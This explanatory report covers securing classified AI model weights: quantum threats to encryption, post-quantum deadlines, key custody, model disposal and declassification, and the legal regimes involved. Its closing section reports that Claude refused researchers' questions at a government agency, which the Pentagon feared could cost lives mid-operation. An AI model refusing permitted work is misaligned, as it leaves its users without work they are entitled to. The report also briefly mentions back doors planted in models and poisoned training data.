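RSA, a common public-key method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number N into its two prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently. His method picks a number a and finds the smallest r for which a^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. If r is even, a^(r/2) − 1 usually shares a factor with N. For N = 15 and a = 7, r is 4, because 7^4 is 2,401, or 160 × 15 + 1. Then 7² − 1 is 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15. Ordinary computers can't find r in a practical amount of time when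 N has hundreds of digits. Shor's approach also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out longer keys as a remedy for either.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for AES. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, searches 2^n keys in about 2^(n/2) steps. For a 256-bit key that is 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. Using a million machines would cut the time only a thousandfold. The NSA therefore treats AES as quantum-resistant and requires 256-bit keys at every classification level.

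The danger to an encrypted model depends mostly on how its key was delivered. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's scheme for confidential computing, the key server encrypts the weights' key, K, with the loader's public key. If that is an RSA or elliptic-curve key, a spy who copies the encrypted weights and records the server's reply could one day recover K and use it to decrypt the AES-encrypted weights. If a courier carries K to the site instead, there is no reply to record. The NSA prefers keys shared in advance like this to post-quantum methods that nobody has yet validated. Couriers are impractical for a network with thousands of machines, but they suit a site that receives a new model twice a year.

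Keeping a stored copy secret for 45 years also requires AES to remain secure. Its predecessor, DES, became a US standard in 1977, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a key in under three days. DES had only 56-bit keys, so AES is far stronger to begin with. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack doesn't affect AES as people use it, but it shows that researchers are still finding new ways to attack the design.

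### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is replacing its encryption too late. Recorded data will become readable while disclosure can still do harm if

x + y > z

where x is the secrecy period, y is the time needed to replace the encryption, and z is the time until a large enough quantum computer exists. The first two add up because the owner keeps sending data under the old encryption until year y, and the last of it has to stay secret for another x years.

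With x = 25 and y = 7, the owner fails the test for any z below 32 years. Seven years is a reasonable guess for y, since it allows two years of delay beyond the government's 2031 deadline for classified systems. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts y at five to ten years or more for national security data, and x at 25 to 75 years or more. For the three invented models, counting from the end of 2026:

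| Model | x | x + y, with y = 7 | At risk if the computer arrives before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 1 year | 8 years | 2034 |
| Imagery recogniser | 25 years | 32 years | 2058 |
| Submarine-sound classifier | 45 years | 52 years | 2078 |

The office assistant's short secrecy period applies only to its weights. Prompts and answers sent over the same link may have to stay secret as long as any other intelligence report.

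Replacing the encryption sooner protects only what the agency sends afterwards. If a spy recorded an encrypted copy of the imagery recogniser as it was sent in 2026, that copy stays at risk until 2051, whatever the agency does later.

### How large a computer would it take?

No existing quantum computer can break RSA at the key sizes people use, and the NSA says it doesn't know when one will. But published estimates of how large a machine is needed have fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) cut this to under a million. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the newest figure found, 22,593. The estimate for a design called Pinnacle falls between the last two.

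| Estimate | Target | Qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | At most 30,000 | 1 hour |

Gidney's two estimates assume the same kind of hardware, so the twentyfold drop came from better mathematics. The lowest figures depend on hardware that is harder to build or less proven. Cat qubits are built to resist one of the two main types of error, so they need less correction, but the same study puts the RSA figure at about 45,000 under less favourable assumptions. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) says Pinnacle is probably not the easiest route,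 because each of its qubits needs connections to ten others. It describes a simpler machine with half a million qubits as a more feasible way to break a 256-bit elliptic curve.

Classified systems that follow the NSA's older rules use at least 3,072-bit RSA keys or 384-bit elliptic curves. Breaking these would take a larger quantum computer than shorter keys would, which delays an attack, but probably not by decades.

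Blanco-Romero and colleagues suggest changing keys often, so that an enemy needs a separate quantum calculation to decrypt each piece of a recording. This helps most when the enemy has to search through a mass of ordinary traffic, and less when the target is a model, which is one valuable file. If the model's owner agreed a new key for every gigabyte, an enemy would need 200 calculations to decrypt a 200-gigabyte model. At an hour each, they would take just over eight days.

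### The post-quantum standards

In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM, which two machines use to agree on a key, matters most for encrypted data that an adversary collects now to decrypt later. The other two are for digital signatures, which prove who issued a message or a program.

ML-KEM hides a secret list of numbers, s, in equations of the form

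b = As + e (mod q)

The grid of numbers A and the result b are public, and anyone could use them to find s with routine algebra if it weren't for the small random errors e. The errors make the known methods far too slow at the sizes in use, even on a quantum computer. ML-KEM keeps keys short by using a grid with a repeating pattern, which makes this a structured lattice problem. An attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

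On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far beyond those in use. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a new review group of 21 cryptographers estimated how many operations it would take to break today's encryption this way. The number has at least 302 digits, so nobody will ever run that attack. But the group expects the attack to be improved, and Anthropic says it is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, which matters for a submarine-sound classifier that must stay secret for decades.

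The cryptographers recommend continuing the move to the new standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. They also favour hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. NIST has chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup to ML-KEM. But in its 2024 guidance, the NSA said it had no plans to add further NIST standards to its approved list. It also generally discouraged hybrids because the added complexity leads to mistakes, which it said defeat more security products than weak mathematics does.

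The NSA is probably right about most traffic, but a secret that has to last 45 years justifies a second layer. The simplest option is to mix a key carried by courier into the one ML-KEM produces. The NSA accepts this in specialised cases, and delivering a model's weights a few times a year looks like one. The two encryptors from different suppliers in the draft SL5 standard wouldn't provide the same protection if both relied on ML-KEM.

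### Deadlines for classified systems

Classified networks count as national security systems, which have their own cryptographic rules. The approved list, CNSA 2.0, requires the strongest version of ML-KEM at all classification levels. The policy CNSSP 15 sets the dates, and the presidential memorandum *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (June 2026) confirmed it as the standard for commercial cryptography on these systems.

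| Date | National security systems | Other federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies must have phased out equipment that can't support it | The most important systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory | The same systems must use post-quantum signatures |
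| 2035 | Target for making every system quantum-resistant | NIST disallows the older public-key methods after this year |

Most of the entries for national security systems allow exceptions. The entries cover commercial equipment, while the NSA's own high-grade encryptors follow separate rules. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST completed its plan for other federal systems on 27 October 2026, and that the plan lets agencies use the older methods between 2030 and 2035 only if they accept the risk.

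The 2027 date may be hard to meet. Agencies generally have to buy products that have passed a government evaluation programme called NIAP. *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that until January 2028 NIAP will still accept products that meet only the older CNSA 1.0 rules. Buyers in 2027 may therefore find few approved products that meet the newer rules. The defence department also planned to wait until 2027 to set up a quantum-resistant root certificate, the starting point for trust in its digital signatures, according to NSA slides by Stern (2026). NIST notes that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

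An enemy can't harvest signatures the way it harvests data, because a forged signature is useful only once the quantum computer exists. But the code that checks signatures is often built permanently into a chip. If a weight enclave still uses such chips when the quantum computer arrives, it could accept a forged signature on a program that copies the weights out. This is a bigger problem for a drone or a warship than for a data center, which tends to replace its AI chips every few years.

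### Lost copies and old keys

An owner can easily lose track of copies long before anyone builds a quantum computer. If an agency saves 20 checkpoints while fine-tuning a model and keeps each one in its main storage and two backups, it has 60 copies to guard. Ten servers running the finished model would hold ten more. The White House memorandum requires agencies to update an inventory of their national security systems every year, but an accurate list of systems doesn't show how many copies of a model they hold.

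Bad records can disrupt work even if nothing is missing. In July 2004, Los Alamos halted most of its work because two classified disks had apparently disappeared. Investigators concluded months later that the disks had never existed and that somebody had only created bar codes for them.

Encryption can make a lost copy harmless. If the owner encrypts every copy before storing it and later destroys the key, nobody can read any of the copies, including forgotten backups. This works only if no readable copy or spare key survives. Drives with classified data generally still have to be shredded.

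Encryption keys need replacing as staff leave and equipment ages. Owners often encrypt the weights with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Changing the second key takes only a moment, but it doesn't stop a former custodian who copied the first key from decrypting the weights. To prevent that, the owner has to re-encrypt the whole file and every backup with a new key. Any copy an enemy has already taken will still open with the old one.

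The owner also has to avoid losing the key. If two custodians each hold half of it and each half has a 1% chance of going missing in any year, the chance of losing the key within 45 years is about 60%. Adi Shamir's secret-sharing method, published in 1979, avoids this by hiding the key K in a formula:

f(t) = K + at + bt² (mod p)

Here a and b are random and p is a large prime. Five custodians receive f(1) to f(5). Any three can reconstruct the curve and recover K, while two learn nothing about K. If the owner replaces missing parts every year, the chance of losing the key over 45 years falls to about 0.04%.

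Whoever opens the file in 2070 will also need software that reads its format and a machine that runs the software. The owner has to keep both working or periodically convert the file, and each conversion briefly creates another readable copy.

### Disposing of drives and AI chips

Drives wear out long before the secrets on them expire. An owner that keeps three copies for 45 years and replaces the drives every five years will have to destroy dozens of drives. Deletion is unreliable on solid-state drives, and the NSA's rules call for grinding classified ones into pieces no larger than 2 millimetres.

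AI chips are a different problem, because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann warned that memory cells holding the same value for a long time can keep a faint physical trace of it. Weights don't change during inference, so they can stay in the same cells for months. Nobody seems to have recovered a model from an unpowered AI chip, and the drives in the same server are a much more likely source of leaks. But a cautious agency may destroy a broken chip and pay for a new one rather than send it back to the manufacturer.

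### Retiring a model

Reviewers can black out an informant's name in an old report and publish the rest, but they have to release a model's weight file whole or not at all. Declassifying the training documents may not help much. If reviewers publish 10,000 reports with only one name blacked out, the model was still trained on the report that included the name.

Executive Order 13526 sets out how agencies declassify records but doesn't cover how to review a file that nobody can read, such as an AI model. Agencies may have unpublished instructions for models. Under any procedure, reviewers would need a list of every document used in training and the date each one's secrecy ends. An agency that doesn't save this list when it trains the model may be unable to reconstruct it 25 years later, and later reviewers would have little choice but to keep the model secret.

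Destroying a model is simpler than protecting it, but US agencies need approval from the National Archives before they destroy federal records, which may well include model weights. Agencies can also have good reasons to keep a model. If its advice led to an air strike on the wrong building, investigators might want to run it again with the same prompt. One encrypted copy on a disconnected drive would be enough for that, and the agency could destroy the others.

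Anthropic says it can't see its models on classified networks, so a company in its position has to take the government's word that a retired model's weights have been destroyed. Even a conscientious agency can only show that it destroyed the copies it knew about.

An owner also cannot destroy copies that an enemy has intercepted. If a navy erases its last copy of a submarine-sound classifier in 2035 and a foreign state decrypts a copy it intercepted earlier in 2045, the navy's submarines are in as much danger as if it had kept the file. The navy should therefore keep a record of what it sent over vulnerable links, so that it knows which submarines are at risk when a quantum computer can break the encryption.

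## Who must protect these models, and what does strict secrecy cost?

When an agency copies a commercial model onto a classified network, classification law governs that copy. The company keeps identical weights in a commercial data center, where it has few specific legal duties to protect them from spies.

### Whom classification law binds

US government staff with access to classified information sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and can go to prison for leaking it. A company needs a facility clearance before it can receive such information. It then must appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme, report suspicious contacts and admit government inspectors.

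Those rules don't cover a model that a company trained with its own money and data. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. Running a copy at the Pentagon doesn't turn the company's original into government information. A custom model is a harder case, because the company produced it for the government.

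Two older laws can make private work secret. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapon designs even if a private citizen works them out alone. It might therefore cover a commercial model that can design warheads, though no court has settled how far that power goes. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application. An AI company can avoid this by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

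An American laboratory's most direct legal duty to protect its model weights may come from European Union law. The US Economic Espionage Act punishes people who steal trade secrets but sets no rules for how companies guard their weights. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market, including the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, but that exemption doesn't cover a model's commercial copy.

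### What Congress and the White House have added

| Measure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 1512: security policy for all the Pentagon's AI | Binding | The Pentagon |
| 2026 defence act, section 1513: security requirements for AI suppliers | Binding on the Pentagon, and on suppliers once it changes its purchasing rules | The Pentagon, then suppliers |
| AI Action Plan of July 2025: standards for high-security data centers | Policy, not law | Agencies |
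| Executive Order 14409: cyber defence of government networks | Binding | Agencies |
| Executive Order 14409: early government access to powerful models | Voluntary | Developers that choose to take part |
| NIST's SP 800-239 on AI data centers | Draft, and voluntary for private companies | Nobody yet |
| 2027 defence bill | Not yet law in mid-October 2026 | Nobody yet |

Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress enacted on 18 December 2025, could do the most to protect the company's copy. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys, then make its contractors follow it. The framework's strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of classified networks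 and other national security systems. A company could therefore have to guard unclassified weights almost as if they were classified.

The section covers AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components", including weights, source code, training data and details of the training methods. On a natural reading, it also covers the copy in the company's own data center. A company could argue that the Pentagon had bought only a custom version and that the public one was a separate product. Under the section, the Pentagon must also tailor its requirements narrowly, which would support that argument.

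Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to report progress on the framework, but set no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the framework must become part of the defence purchasing regulations and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Until then, only the Pentagon has the duty.

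Section 1512 has firmer deadlines. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI and until 31 August 2026 to report on threats and defences (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorised access, among other risks (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

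The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy document, calls for technical standards for data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable states, and for agencies to use classified computing more. NIST's draft came from this plan. Neither document binds private companies.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, is mostly about computer networks and AI-assisted hacking. It gave the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to prioritise those systems' cyber defence. It also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before other trusted partners get them, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Those rules would protect a company's weights while officials test them. The order sets no security standard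 for the developer's own premises, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The next defence act could add a duty to report failures. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House bill would set up a programme to record and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon. The House and Senate committee texts were still separate in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Another Senate bill, published by GovInfo, the government's document service, lists the theft of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon.

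### RAND's four options

American law thus reaches the company's copy mainly through what the government buys. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for alternatives in seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. Their RAND report sets out four options:

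| Option | Who would have to comply | Main penalty | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by Congress and enforced by a new institute | All developers of high-risk models | Fines or suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Developers that want government business | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
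| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements. Nobody has tried any of these regimes on AI developers at full scale, so there are no results to compare.

RAND gives federal authorisation a medium score partly because strict demands might drive companies away. The Pentagon probably has more bargaining power than that suggests. Two months after it barred Anthropic, it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and several other companies for classified work. But authorisation doesn't cover developers that don't want government customers, so a spy looking for a good general model could steal one of theirs instead. Only the first option covers those developers too.

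The choice among the four hardly matters for a submarine-sound classifier, because its builder would be a cleared contractor or a government laboratory already subject to classification law.

### Paying for SL5 before anyone needs it

A legal duty to meet SL5 would be useless if no building or chip could meet it. Nevo, who led RAND's original work on security levels, therefore wants the government to pay for a two-to-three-year effort to make SL5 possible. He argues that companies will underinvest because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door to use in wartime, the company loses no profit in peacetime.

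His plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that only run finished models. These would host sensitive government work. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous to lose. Full-scale data centers would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories.

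Nevo calls the aim "optionality": having the tools ready without necessarily using them. Early work is worth paying for if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the government will need SL5 before it could otherwise have it, H is the harm from being without it in the meantime, and C is the cost of starting now. Suppose p is 10%. Pilots that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile if H were above $10 billion, which is plausible for a model whose loss would expose a submarine fleet. A $30 billion programme would need H to be above $300 billion, and that is much harder to show. The case for starting now is therefore strong for the pilots and still open for the full-scale sites.

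The government could afford $30 billion. Spread over five years, it would come to $6 billion a year, about half a percent of the $1.15 trillion that the House bill would authorise for defence in 2027. A bigger risk is that a hall designed around the AI chips of 2026 may not suit those of 2031. Small pilots limit that risk, and some of the groundwork, such as vetting procedures and verified software, doesn't depend on one generation of chips.

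Nevo also gave strategic direction to the RAND study of governance options. Much of the public case for SL5 comes from a small group of people, so agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Rules in the United Kingdom and China

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 binds civil servants, the armed forces and government contractors. The National Security Act 2023 made stealing trade secrets for a foreign power an offence punishable by up to 14 years in prison, so a spy who took a British company's model weights could face that charge even if they weren't classified. Like the American espionage laws, the 2023 act punishes theft but does not specify how companies must protect their models. The government's code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

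Little is public about the models themselves. In September 2025 Google announced a £400 million contract to supply the Ministry of Defence with a cloud service isolated from the internet. In the announcement, Google didn't say which models will run there or how the ministry would classify a model trained on secret data.

China revised its state secrets law in 2024. Unless other rules apply, top secret information stays secret for at most 30 years, secret information for 20 and confidential information for 10. Staff who leave secret work face temporary restrictions on travel and new jobs. The law also created a category of "work secrets" for official information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if leaked. This category could cover a great deal, and outsiders can't tell whether it includes model weights.

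Chinese military units have asked in public procurement notices for systems built on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so only what the military adds to such a system would be secret. China may well have detailed rules for protecting those additions, but the rules would probably be secret too. The limited public evidence is a reason not to compare how well the two countries guard their models.

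### Does secrecy slow research and hide failures?

In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh how much each security requirement would slow AI development against its benefit. Mitch and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could shut out small firms, which can't spread the cost of guards and shielded rooms over many customers.

Nevo replies that preparing the tools doesn't slow anyone down, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. That is true of a pilot facility but less convincing for written standards, because NIST's voluntary guidance has often become contract requirements. Supporters have a stronger case when they limit the strictest rules to sites that only run finished models, where there is little research to slow.

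Secrecy can also protect an agency from embarrassment. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the victims found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and neglected maintenance, and contained little about the equipment. An appeals court later refused to reopen the case because it thought even details of the aircraft might have been useful to an enemy at the time. If a classified model gave bad advice, the agency using it could also claim that releasing the records would harm security, and that claim might sometimes be correct.

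Critics of strict secrecy have a current example in the government's handling of Executive Order 14409. The tests and the threshold for deciding which models count as powerful are classified. The voluntary framework for developers is unclassified, but the White House won't publish it, The Next Web reports. Companies that came to Washington could review it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful attended, which left smaller laboratories unsure whether the rules covered them. It is hard to see a security reason for withholding the procedure for joining, though there is one for hiding the tests.

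Supporters of secrecy answer that outsiders don't have to do the checking. NIST (2026) announced agreements that allow testing in classified settings, and under which developers often give government evaluators versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Congressional committees can also hear secret evidence.

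Cleared evaluators can find faults that the public cannot, but they work for the government that bought the model and may be unable to publish what they find. The committees depend largely on what agencies choose to report, so a reporting duty like the one in the House bill matters more than another promise of openness.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all the information about a model as one secret. An agency can keep the weights secret and still publish how many serious errors the model made, who investigated them and whether the model stayed in use. Some of those figures would help an enemy, such as how often a sonar classifier misses a target, but an office assistant's error rate rarely would.

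### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude reached classified systems in late 2024 through a platform run by the software company Palantir, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon later demanded that AI companies allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued.

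Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms, but secrecy shaped the arguments. In the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic defended itself by citing its lack of access to deployed models, Newsday reports. It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it, according to Axios. Without access, Anthropic also couldn't check whether the Pentagon respected the company's limits.

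On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation because the law behind it is about sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this one covers risks from "any person". The majority didn't require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge would have.

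By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two other pieces of evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

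The Pentagon's concern about refusals is reasonable, since a commander can't renegotiate a model's limits in the middle of a battle. It also has a good reason not to let a company watch how the military uses its model. The company would learn about secret operations, and its staff and systems would become targets for foreign spies. In the Pentagon's view, elected officials and courts, not a supplier, should decide what is lawful.

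A company that can't observe its model can limit its use only by writing limits into the contract or training the model to refuse. The Pentagon rejected contractual limits, and the court treated the effects of training as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's arrangement offers a third way, with cleared engineers and the company's own safety software on the classified deployment, but it gives more people access to the secrets. It would also help engineers learn about ordinary errors and correct them in the next version.

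The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The designation stays in force until the court acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.
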